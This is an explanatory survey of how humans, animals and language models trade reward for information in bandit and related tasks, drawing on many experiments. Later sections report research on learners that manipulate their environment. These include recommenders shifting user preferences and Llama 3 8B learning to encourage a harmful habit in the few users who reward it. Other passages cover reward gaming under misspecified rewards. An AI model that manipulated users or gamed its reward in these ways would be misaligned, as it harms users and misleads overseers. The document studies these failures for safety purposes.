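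GPT-4o kept the counts correctly and had little trouble picking the arm with the highest draw. But in many runs at a temperature of 1 or below, its draws favoured the arm with the most successes so far, as if its beliefs were more certain than the counts justified. GPT-4o struggled to turn counts into uncertainty, which is a subtler tracking failure than bad arithmetic. At a temperature of 1.2, however, the system's regret over 100 pulls was lower than that of ordinary Thompson sampling. The experiment can't show whether GPT-4o values information, because the algorithm decided how to explore.

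Another way to separate the explanations is to let players learn without giving up reward. *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026) uses four buttons, one of which shows red 90% of the time while the others show red half the time. The player presses buttons for 2 to 15 rounds and then names the biased one. Presses earn nothing, so this isn't a standard bandit. In some rounds, one or more buttons are unavailable.

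Perfect play finds the biased button in 67.8% of games. The 46 people who completed the study found it in about 61%, and the best language model, GPT-5 mini, did about as well. Guiomar and colleagues split each player's shortfall into the loss from pressing uninformative buttons and the loss from drawing the wrong conclusion from the results. Across eight models, longer reasoning cut the loss from wrong conclusions by 10.9 percentage points, but the loss from uninformative presses by only 3.0. Several models drew conclusions at least as well as people did, but every model chose its presses worse than people, and the difference was significant for all but one model.

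GPT-5 without extended reasoning pressed buttons almost regardless of what it had seen. The task offered no reward, so the model couldn't have been protecting one. A model can therefore fail to gather useful information even when that is its only task. The remaining difficulty was deciding which observation would help, and longer reasoning improved that only a little.

None of these experiments directly measures how much reward a model will give up for information. An experiment could do so by keeping the record of past pulls the same and changing only the number of pulls left. For example, the doctor whose established medicine cured 60% of patients had reason to try the new one with four patients left but not with three. If a model made the same choice in such a case with three pulls left as with 50, it would not be treating information as a means to later reward, however low its regret.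 It would be just as easy to reverse the goal by asking the model to collect as few successes as possible. The main experiments above did neither, so they provide little evidence about whether models with different goals converge on seeking information.

### Newer models and misleading labels

Austin and colleagues tested three models newer than GPT-4. With meaningless labels, two of them explored about as well as UCB. But the test was easy, because there were only three arms and, in the main results, each arm always gave the same reward (75, 50 or 25), so pulling each arm once was enough to find the best one. Each condition also had only ten runs.

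Informative labels changed the results greatly. When Austin and colleagues labelled the worst arm "Highest" and the best arm "Lowest", Qwen's regret rose to between 0.71 and 0.90, depending on the story, and OLMo's to between 0.79 and 1.00, where 1.00 means it pulled only the worst arm. Gemini's regret was much lower, at 0.17 to 0.27, though it reached 0.56 when the clothing labels suggested the wrong garment for the user.

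The models may still value information. Labels are usually honest, and someone who gets 25 from an arm called "Highest" may reasonably expect less from the others. Leike and Hutter's theorem showed that almost any refusal to explore is optimal under some belief. Warning the models that the labels might be misleading was a better test, because it gives a reward-seeking learner a reason to try the other arms. The warning increased the number of arms tried only slightly, whereas adding the instruction "Make sure to explore" increased it significantly.

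Austin and colleagues also lowered every payoff by 100, to −25, −50 and −75. The differences between the arms stayed the same, but OLMo and Qwen explored much more. The models' initial payoff estimates may have been near zero. A greedy learner with such estimates would leave an arm that returned −50 for an untried one because its estimated payoff was higher. The extra exploration therefore need not reflect a higher value placed on information.

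A stronger model can explore when it no longer needs to. *LatentGym* (2026) describes a run in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to identify the best of five buttons in each of ten consecutive tasks. The answer alternated between red and purple from one task to the next. Claude tested the buttons afresh every time, took between 8 and 20 turns per task, and never referred to the earlier winners. It found the right button in eight tasks. Its score for a correct answer fell by about 0.015 per turn, so it lost points gathering information that it could have inferred from earlier tasks. This is only one run, but a model that explores in the same way regardless of the evidence it already has may be following a routine instead of estimating the value of more information.

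## Experiments with people

Since 2014, psychologists have tested people by keeping the evidence fixed and changing only the number of choices left, which the main tests of language models did not do. Someone who wants information only as a means should try an unfamiliar arm more readily when more choices remain, because the information bonus grows with the horizon, while someone who simply likes unfamiliar options should like them just as much on the last choice.

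### The horizon task

In *Humans Use Directed and Random Exploration to Solve the Explore–Exploit Dilemma*, Wilson, Geana and colleagues (2014) had 31 students play 320 short games with two slot machines. Each play paid between 1 and 100 points, and each machine's payouts varied around its own fixed average with a standard deviation of 8. The two averages differed by 4 to 30 points.

In the first four plays of every game, the screen showed the player which machine to use. In some games the player used each machine twice, and in others the player used one machine once and the other three times. The player then had either one free choice or six, and could see from the start how many. Past payoffs stayed on the screen.

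Wilson and colleagues analysed only the first free choice. Later choices are harder to interpret because people play the better machine more often, so the less familiar machine is usually also the one that looks worse. The forced plays prevent this problem on the first free choice. *The effect of atomoxetine on random and directed exploration in humans* explains that some people approach or avoid ambiguous options whatever the horizon, and that comparing each person's behaviour in the longer games with their baseline in the one-choice games controls for this.

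The analysis describes each player with a simple formula, which Feng, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *The dynamics of explore–exploit decisions reveal a signal-to-noise mechanism for random exploration*, write as

probability of choosing the left machine = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ΔR + A × ΔI + B) / (√2 × σ)))

Here ΔR is the left machine's average payoff so far minus the right machine's. ΔI is +1 if the left machine is less familiar, −1 if the right one is, and 0 if the player has used both equally. B is any preference for the left side. A is the information bonus in points, measured from the player's choices. For a player with no side preference, it is how far the less familiar machine's average payoff can fall below the other's before the player is equally likely to choose either. σ is *decision noise*, the part of the choice that the formula can't predict. A rise in A from the one-choice to the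 six-choice games is *directed exploration*, and a rise in σ is *random exploration*.

Both can lead a player to choose a machine when it looks worse, but their effects differ when it looks better. The table gives the formula's predictions for three invented players.

| Player | Less familiar machine 8 points behind | Level | 8 points ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus, noise of 8 | 33% | 50% | 67% |
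| Bonus of 8, noise of 8 | 50% | 67% | 80% |
| No bonus, noise of 16 | 41% | 50% | 59% |

Most of the students sought more information and chose more randomly when they had more choices left. With six choices left, they chose the less familiar machine half the time even when its average was 8 points lower. Of the 30 players in the analysis, 25 had a larger information bonus with six choices left than with one, and 28 had more decision noise.

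### Replications and a reliability problem

The group result has held up well. *Random Exploration is Random* (Luo, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) pooled data from 1,392 people and more than 1.2 million trials, and found that both the bonus and the noise were larger with six choices left. *Exploration heuristics decrease during youth* reports that, in an apple-picking version of the task, young people more strongly preferred less familiar options when they had six apples to pick, even though those options had lower expected values. The effect did not differ detectably between age groups.

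The effect also appears outside this task. In *Exploratory choice reflects the future value of information* (Rich and Gureckis, 2018), people could approach or avoid an uncertain prospect. They explored more when they expected to encounter the prospect more often in future. When they did not know how many encounters to expect, they still responded to how often each prospect came up.

The effect is much harder to measure in one person. Witte, Thalmann and Schulz (2025), in *Model-based exploration is measurable across tasks but not linked to personality*, tested 175 people twice, six weeks apart. On a scale where 1 means that the second test perfectly reproduces the differences between people, directed exploration in the horizon task scored 0.30. The score is low partly because the measure subtracts one noisy estimate from another. This makes the task a poor way of finding out who seeks information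 most, but it doesn't cast doubt on the average effect, which appeared in both sessions.

Witte and colleagues also challenge the usual description of the effect. In the six-choice games alone, the preference for the less familiar machine was weak in the first session and indistinguishable from zero in the second. Players avoided the less familiar machine when they had one choice left, and avoided it less when they had six. This still fits the view that information is a means, since more future choices made that machine relatively more attractive. But a smaller aversion is little evidence that people were willing to give up points for information.

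Their version may have given players little reason to explore. In its six-choice games, one more play of the less familiar machine never changed which machine had the higher estimated payoff. With another team's payoffs, which were noisier, it did so in 12.5% of rounds, and the new estimate was more accurate in about three quarters of those. The players couldn't know this in advance, but their greater interest in the unfamiliar machine with six choices left looks more like a rule of thumb than a calculation of what the next play would be worth. (They also had to remember past payoffs, which the original task displayed.)

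### Too much exploration or too little

Wilson and colleagues found that people's information bonus was larger than an optimal policy's. The following rough calculation of the difference is not theirs. Suppose a player starts with no idea of either machine's average, has used one machine once and the other three times, and will settle on one for good after the next play. With six choices left, playing the less familiar machine next is worthwhile only if it is less than about 3.9 points behind. The students still chose it half the time when it was 8 points behind. The limit would be somewhat different for a player who could keep adjusting, but this suggests that the students gave up roughly twice as much as the information was worth.

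In a simpler experiment, reported in *The effects of time horizon and guided choices on explore-exploit decisions*, Wang, Gerken and colleagues had 40 people play two machines. Each machine gave a fixed whole number of points from 1 to 5, so one play revealed its value. The first play was forced, and 1, 2, 5 or 10 free choices followed. The better option can be calculated exactly. If the forced machine gives 4 points and five choices remain, staying with it yields 20 points. Trying the other machine yields an average of 3 points, and then four plays of whichever is better yield an average of 4.2 each, for a total of 19.8, so the player should stay. With ten choices left, staying yields 40 points and trying the other machine yields an average of 40.8, so the player should try it.

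The next table extends this calculation, assuming that the payoffs of the two machines are independent. The last column is what people did.

| Free choices left | Try the other machine if the forced one pays | Best rate of trying it | People's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 or less | 60% | 70.2% |
| 5 | 3 or less | 60% | 71.7% |
| 10 | 4 or less | 80% | 74.2% |

People explored too much with few choices left and slightly too little with many. Their exploration rate rose by 4 percentage points as the number of choices left increased, when it should have risen by 20. Random slips would pull the rate towards 50%, so they could explain the shortfall in the third row but not the excess in the first two. If the excess came from games in which the forced machine gave 4, it also made little difference to the score, because the mistake loses 0.2 points with five choices left.

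People do much worse when payoffs drift. Witte and colleagues also used a task with four arms whose average payoffs changed gradually over 200 pulls, regardless of the player's choices. Seeking out neglected arms would have greatly raised players' rewards, but on average they avoided them. *Human exploration strategically balances approaching and avoiding uncertainty* suggests that limited mental capacity may be the reason, since people usually approach uncertainty but avoid it when overall uncertainty is highest. Whether people explore too much or too little therefore depends on the task, and no single percentage describes the error.

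### Noise that grows with the horizon

An optimal player has no decision noise, so the rise in noise with the horizon needs an explanation. The formula has only a few parameters, and the "noise" could be a sensible pattern that it misses. Luo and colleagues trained several kinds of neural network to predict people's choices from the same information. Without knowing who was playing, the networks predicted 81.1% of first free choices when one choice was left and 73.1% when six were left, compared with 80.7% and 73.2% for the simple formula. Adding the player's identity or the history of earlier games did not eliminate the difference in accuracy between the two horizons, so much of the extra variability is probably random.

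Random choice can be a way to gain information. A player who chooses more randomly when there are enough choices left to use what they learn is controlling exploration, but only crudely, because randomness doesn't favour the more informative machine. Luo and colleagues found that choices became more predictable as a six-choice game went on. But even the last choice was less predictable than the only choice in a one-choice game, although in both cases there was no later choice to inform. Some of the randomness must therefore come from something other than the number of choices left.

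Directed and random exploration seem to be separate processes. *A causal role for right frontopolar cortex* reports that magnetic stimulation of a region at the front of the brain affected directed but not random exploration. Even directed exploration may not involve tracking uncertainty, though. In a task with three arms, *Human complex exploration strategies are enriched by noradrenaline-modulated heuristics* found that the best model of people's choices gave a bonus to arms they had never seen, instead of a UCB-style bonus, which varies with uncertainty and needs much more computation.

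### Wanting to know for its own sake

People also seek information that they cannot use. Kobayashi and Ravaioli (2019) had a computer draw one prize from each of two lotteries and pay the participant the sum. Before the payment, participants had to choose one of the two prizes to see. Their choice could not affect the payment. This design can show which information people prefer, but not whether they would give anything up to get it.

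In *Intrinsic Valuation of Information in Decision Making under Uncertainty*, Bennett, Bode and colleagues (2016) let participants pay part of their winnings to learn the result of a lottery early. Many paid, although knowing early had no effect on the result. Stagner and Zentall (2010) found a similar sacrifice in pigeons, in *Suboptimal choice behavior by pigeons*. One option gave food 20% of the time, with a coloured light that showed whether food was coming, and the other gave food 50% of the time, with uninformative lights. The pigeons strongly preferred the first option, giving up more than half their food. They may have been drawn to the light that meant food rather than to information itself, and Bennett and colleagues' participants may have paid to end the suspense. In both experiments, the information could not help them get more reward.

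The neuroscientists Peterson and Verstynen go further and propose that exploration serves learning alone. They think exploration and exploitation conflict only if both must serve reward. In their account, an animal has two separate aims, collecting reward and learning about the world, and pursues whichever is currently worth more.

If people valued information only for its own sake, the horizon should not matter in Wilson's task. The next play of the less familiar machine teaches the player the same amount whether one choice is left or six, but people value it more when six are left. A person who wanted information only as a means, however, would never pay to learn a lottery result early. Neither view fits all the evidence, and the obvious compromise is that people have some taste for information itself and value it more when they can use it. This would also explain why Wang and Gerken's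 participants explored too much at short horizons and responded too weakly to long ones.

A defender of the learning-only view could reply that a longer game offers more to learn, which might make people more curious from the start. One could test this by giving players six plays but letting the computer choose the last five. Curious players would still have as much to learn, but players who wanted information only to earn more reward couldn't use it, so they should choose as if only one play were left.

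Patience offers another test, since people who discount later rewards steeply have less to gain from information. *Temporal discounting correlates with directed exploration but not with random exploration* found that people who discounted more did less directed exploration. But this link came mainly from the one-choice games, where information has no later use, so it is weak evidence that patient people explore because they expect to benefit.

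### From people to learners in general

Wang, Gerken and colleagues built their task mainly for rats, which ran between two feeders that each gave a fixed number of drops of sugar water. Like people, rats tried the other feeder more often when the known one gave little. But four rats that played both games with one free choice and games with six tried the unknown feeder less when six choices remained, the opposite of what people do and of what a reward-maximising learner should do. In another experiment, the rats tried the unknown feeder 27.5% of the time even when the known one gave five drops, the most that any feeder could give. Wang and colleagues tested whether rats explore more in changeable surroundings and concluded that this could not explain the difference from people. With only four rats the result needs repeating, but it is a reason not to assume that the human pattern is typical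 of animals that pursue rewards.

Evolution could have produced the human pattern without anyone planning ahead. If information was usually useful to our ancestors, natural selection could have favoured a taste for it that persists even when the information is useless, much as a designer adds a bonus to an algorithm. That would support the claim that information is worth having, but people would be seeking it for its own sake rather than as a means. A fixed taste less easily explains the response to the horizon, but that response could still be a habit, because people learn early in life to try new things at the start of a long stay and not on the last day. Luo and colleagues found the extra unpredictability with six choices left in players' first game, so practice at the task cannot be its only source, though practice in ordinary life could be.

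The experiments also barely vary people's goals. The closest they come is a version of the horizon task in which players lose points instead of gaining them. People then choose the more uncertain machine more often, as *Learning the value of information and reward over time* notes, but having six choices instead of one increases their information seeking by the same amount as it does with gains. Players in both versions still want the higher number. A better test would pay half of them for collecting as few points as possible. The payoffs in Wilson's task scatter evenly around each average, so information should be equally useful to both groups, and the difference between one-choice and six-choice behaviour should be the same in each.

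## When the learner's choices change its surroundings

Exploring in a bandit problem can do only limited harm. A doctor who tries an unfamiliar medicine lowers one patient's chance of a cure by at most the difference between two medicines' cure rates. Further trials lose their value as results come in, and she still has the same medicines to choose from afterwards.

These limits come from the rules of the bandit problem, one of which is that choosing an option doesn't change how well it works. Antibiotics break this rule. Prescribing one often enough breeds resistant bacteria and lowers its cure rate, so a doctor who keeps testing it changes the rate she is trying to measure. In other situations, the learner can give up some reward to get information without pulling an arm, or its choices determine what it can observe later.

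### When a choice changes later payoffs

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied learners meant to be short-sighted. One of their tests looks like a two-armed bandit to the learner, which chooses to cooperate or defect and sees only its reward. But the reward also depends on what the learner did in the previous round.

| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
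|---|---|---|
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |

Cooperating lowers the learner's reward by 0.5 now and raises it by 1 in the next round. A learner with a discount factor of zero ignores the next round, so it should always defect. Krueger and colleagues wanted it to defect, because a learner that gives up reward now to improve its later situation might also try to improve it by changing what people want.

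Ordinary training produced learners that defected. The researchers then added an outer loop, *population-based training*, which trains many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. With large populations and frequent replacements, the learners often came to cooperate, even though each one's training still counted only its current reward. Krueger and colleagues suggest two reasons. The outer loop can judge learners over a longer period, and a learner that cooperates now probably cooperated in the previous round, so it tends to score well.

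That correlation can mislead a learner even without an outer loop. Suppose a learner keeps an average reward for each action and usually repeats its last action. Its average for cooperating then comes mostly from rounds that followed cooperation, which pay 0, and its average for defecting comes mostly from rounds that followed defection, which pay −0.5. Cooperation looks better, although defecting always pays 0.5 more in the current round. A learner of this kind mostly cooperated in 10 of 30 runs, but only when the researchers gave it a particular starting state and an invented first memory. A bandit algorithm's averages can be badly wrong if an arm's payoff depends on earlier pulls.

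Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. A small neural network learned to predict which article each user would click. Showing people an article increased their interest in its topic, and users who liked what they saw came back more often. The network could therefore become more accurate by learning what users liked, or by ending up with users who were easier to predict.

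They trained 20 networks at a time, each with its own copy of the user population. In 20 trials, an outer loop copied the most accurate networks every ten steps, and another 20 trials ran without it. The outer loop made the networks accurate sooner, but the mix of users and their interests also changed faster, and interests changed more overall. When networks of equal accuracy were compared, the outer loop increased change only above 60% accuracy and reduced it at low accuracy. The researchers designed the simulated users to be changeable, so the experiment shows that an outer loop can increase such changes, but not how much change real recommenders cause.

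The proposed remedy, *context swapping*, moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so another learner faces the results of its choices. In the simple tests, this reduced cooperation to near its usual level, though learners in small populations with very short intervals still cooperated up to 20% of the time. In the recommender simulation, it did not noticeably reduce the changes in users. The copies in that simulation grow different over time, so a network that moves between them meets users who need different predictions.

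Information seeking is harder to identify outside a bandit, and the recommender is an unclear case. A doctor whose medicines have fixed effects can predict results better only by learning about those effects. A recommender can also improve its predictions by making its users more predictable, so a falling error rate doesn't show whether it has learned about its users or changed them.

### Short-sighted systems since 2020

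*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) later used the same simulation and found that context swapping looked effective at first but eventually led to more drift. The paper's own method removed the recommender's incentive to influence preferences, yet preferences still drifted. This happened because an accurate recommender shows users the same topic more often, which makes their interests shift faster, even if the recommender gains nothing from the shift.

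*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) reports that most deployed recommenders still optimised immediate engagement, and that the standard way of training language models on ratings of single replies is similarly short-sighted.

A learner can influence the person giving the reward even in a one-step problem. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Llama 3 8B to win approval from simulated users. In one setting, users of a therapy chatbot described a harmful habit, the model replied once and the user rated the reply, so the model had no later reward to prepare for. Even when only 2% of users would reward encouragement of the habit, the model learned to recognise those users and encourage their habit while treating the others appropriately.

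In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) deliberately make an agent short-sighted. They train it on immediate reward plus an overseer's estimate of how useful each action will be later. This removes the incentive to set up later rewards in ways the overseer does not understand. The agent can still game the reward in one step, and the method may make it less capable.

*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) also reports evidence of lasting feedback on a live platform, from a randomised field experiment with a temporary campaign meant to promote social good. The recommender learned from users' behaviour during the campaign, and the platform remained more engaging afterwards. The paper suggests that platforms could use such campaigns deliberately to discover hidden preferences. However, if a campaign changes users' preferences, it can't cleanly measure what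 they were before.

### Paying to ask a human

Jeon and Van Roy (2024), in *Aligning AI Agents via Information-Directed Sampling*, keep the arms fixed but hide the rewards. Each arm produces outcome 1 with an unknown probability φ and outcome 0 otherwise. The agent sees the outcome, but not how much the human values it. Instead of pulling an arm, it can ask the human a question about that arm, which gives a reward of −1. The human says yes with probability θ, which measures their preference for outcome 1 on that arm. The arm's average reward is

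φ × θ + (1 − φ) × (1 − θ)

The agent starts with uniform beliefs about every φ and θ. A question always carries a larger penalty than a pull, so a reward-maximising agent would ask only to gain information.

Suppose one arm always produces outcome 1, the agent has no idea how much the human values that outcome, and a second arm is known to give a reward of 0.5. Without asking the human, the agent expects 0.5 per round from either arm. If it asks and the human answers yes, it expects 2/3 per round from the first arm. If the answer is no, it uses the second. One question therefore raises its average to 7/12, a gain of 1/12 per round. Asking reduces the agent's reward by 1 and uses a round in which it would have earned 0.5 by pulling an arm, so asking is worthwhile only if more than 18 rounds remain afterward.

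An agent can explore too much here by asking too often or by trying poor arms too often. If it asks once every 100 rounds, its regret grows by at least 10,000 every million rounds. An agent that keeps choosing every action with a fixed minimum probability also has regret that grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

Thompson sampling makes the opposite mistake and never asks questions. It only chooses actions that might turn out to be the best, and a question that pays −1 can never be better than an arm that pays at least 0. Without any answers, every arm's expected reward stays at 0.5 however many outcomes the agent sees, so the agent does no better than chance. Jeon and Van Roy say that UCB has the same flaw.

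They also tested agents that gather information for a fixed period and then always choose what looks best. With 16 arms and 16 questions, a 3,200-round period includes 1,600 questions, and a 16,000-round period includes 8,000. In ten random problems, even these agents often failed to find the best arm. Information-directed sampling, which weighs expected reward loss against expected information gain, did much better. Its regret grew roughly with the square root of the number of rounds, though Jeon and Van Roy proved only a weaker upper bound of about the three-quarters power. Because its designers built in the information seeking, its success shows only that information is worth giving up some reward to get.

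### When the learner controls what it can see

In an ordinary bandit, the learner always sees the reward from the arm it pulls. *Beyond Optimism* (2024) describes environments where the learner may first have to press a button to turn on monitoring, and lose some reward by doing so. In one example, an agent can collect a small coin or a large one that takes more steps to reach, but it can't see what either is worth until it presses the button. An optimistic agent assumes the best about anything it hasn't measured, so it values both coins equally and takes the small one, which is closer. Like Thompson sampling with the questions, it skips an action, here pressing the button, that is useful only for the information it provides.

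Access to information can depend on an agent's equipment and surroundings. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2025) mentions rewards that are visible only while the agent carries a special item or works in an area with instruments. In *Beyond Optimism*, access can also depend on the battery level of a measuring device and the location of a human expert. If the information would help, agents with very different goals would have reason to charge the battery and stay near the expert. Seeking information would then lead them to protect resources and access, which a bandit learner has no reason to do. The agent's power, as measured by its state, could now change too.

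None of this helps if the rewards can never be observed. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (2025) calls such cases hopeless, because the agent can never know whether its policy is the best.

An agent can also lose access to information permanently. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) describes a machine with a display and an alarm that will ring once after an unknown delay or never ring. At the start, the agent chooses between two permanent modes. One immediately reveals whether the alarm will ever ring and then turns off the display. The other keeps the display showing random digits and colours but never gives that answer. If the agent chooses the display, then however long the alarm stays silent, the agent can't rule out that it will ring later.

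Several common exploration rewards lead the agent to prefer the display. Rewards for surprising observations do so at every discount factor between 0 and 1, and a standard reward for rarely seen observations does so over any period of 64 steps or more. The agent keeps earning these rewards from the display even though it already knows how the display works and can learn nothing from it. Viteri and colleagues prove that rewarding the total information gained about which world is real, without discounting, avoids this problem when there are finitely many possible worlds.

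### When a designer rewards the means

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) shows how badly an agent can behave when its designer rewards a useful step as if it were the goal. The agent in the paper's example moves between three states. It waits a long time in a common state, where the reward is 0. It then passes through an intermediate state, where the reward is −1, and reaches a goal state with a large reward before returning to the common state. It can stay in the intermediate state indefinitely.

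Suppose reaching the goal gives a reward of 100 and the wait lasts 100 steps on average. A full cycle takes about 102 steps and earns 99, or 0.97 per step. Now suppose the designer mistakenly gives the intermediate state a reward of 1 instead of −1. With this mistake, a full cycle earns 101/102, or 0.99 per step, while staying in the intermediate state earns 1 per step. The agent therefore maximizes the mistaken reward by staying there forever, and its true average reward is −1, the worst possible.

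Marklund and colleagues define the mistake as mixing a state's reward with its *value*, the later reward the agent can expect from there. With these numbers, a mixture containing just over 2% value is enough to trap the agent. They prove that for any fixed minimum share of value, however small, the agent gets stuck if the goal's reward is large enough and the wait is long enough. Their example has a rewarding state the agent cannot visit often and a useful but unrewarding state it can visit as often as it likes.

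The mistake can arise when a system learns rewards from human choices. People comparing two short clips of an agent tend to prefer the one that ends closer to success, and a standard method treats that preference as a sign of immediate reward. In *Reward Learning*, Van Roy (2025) describes an agent trained this way on *Montezuma's Revenge*. The agent had to climb a ladder on the way to a key, but it stopped at the top. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem covers only the three-state example, and that their exact definition of the mistake probably won't hold in real settings.

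An exploration bonus also rewards a means to an end, though they do not apply the result to bonuses. Suppose a doctor waits 100 days on average for each patient. A diagnostic test takes a day and gives a reward of -1, and treating the patient the next day gives a reward of 100. One test tells her all she needs to know. If a designer adds a bonus of 2 for every test, each test gives a net reward of 1, and the numbers are the same as before. She earns the most by repeating the test on her first patient forever and never treating anyone.

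A bonus of at most 2 per round can't lower the best average reward by more than 2. In a bandit whose best arm gives a reward of 100, the learner can pull that arm every round, so the loss would be at most 2%. The doctor can treat a patient only about once in 102 days, so her average reward without the bonus is below 1, and the same bonus eliminates it. Giving the bonus only for the first test on each patient would prevent this.

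*BAMDP Shaping* (Lidayan, Dennis and Russell, 2024) compares two bonuses in a one-state problem with 100 levers, only one of which gives a reward. A bonus for variety in the last ten pulls kept drawing the agent away from the rewarding lever. The other bonus depends on how many different levers the agent has tried so far, and equals γ times the new count, minus the old count. Once the agent has tried all 100 levers, with γ at 0.9, this bonus is −10 whichever lever it pulls, so it no longer affects the agent's choice. Agents with this bonus explored more than agents without one and still learned to pull the rewarding lever every time.

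Even a bonus for genuine changes in belief can be too large. In a test described in *Bayesian Residual Policy Optimization* (2020), an agent learned so much about a door by crashing into it that the bonus outweighed the penalty for the crash.

### What calling a system a bandit guarantees

"Bandit" describes a designer's model of the learner's surroundings. If the model is right, and no choice changes later payoffs or what the learner can observe, a reward-maximising learner has no reason to gather resources or protect its access to information.

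A system can be harmful even when a bandit model describes it correctly, because the reward may measure the wrong thing. Williams and colleagues simulated therapy chats that each had one reply and one rating, so the chats fit a bandit model that also takes account of who the user is. The chatbot's replies were harmful because harmful advice earned high ratings.

A bandit model can also leave out effects of the deployed system. Krueger and colleagues note that researchers often treat content recommendation as a bandit problem, though recommendations can change both what people like and who keeps using the service. A recommender that plans with a bandit model assigns no value to changing its users, because the model leaves out that possibility, but it can still change them. If a company runs several versions for a month and keeps the one with the most clicks, it may favour versions that change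 users in ways that increase clicks. This selection is an outer loop, even if each version chooses recommendations only to get the next click.

A designer could partly test whether earlier choices change later payoffs by showing randomly chosen groups of users different recommendations for a month, then showing everyone the same articles for a day. If the groups click at different rates, the earlier choices have changed later payoffs and the system is not a bandit. If they click at the same rates, slower changes could still appear over a year.
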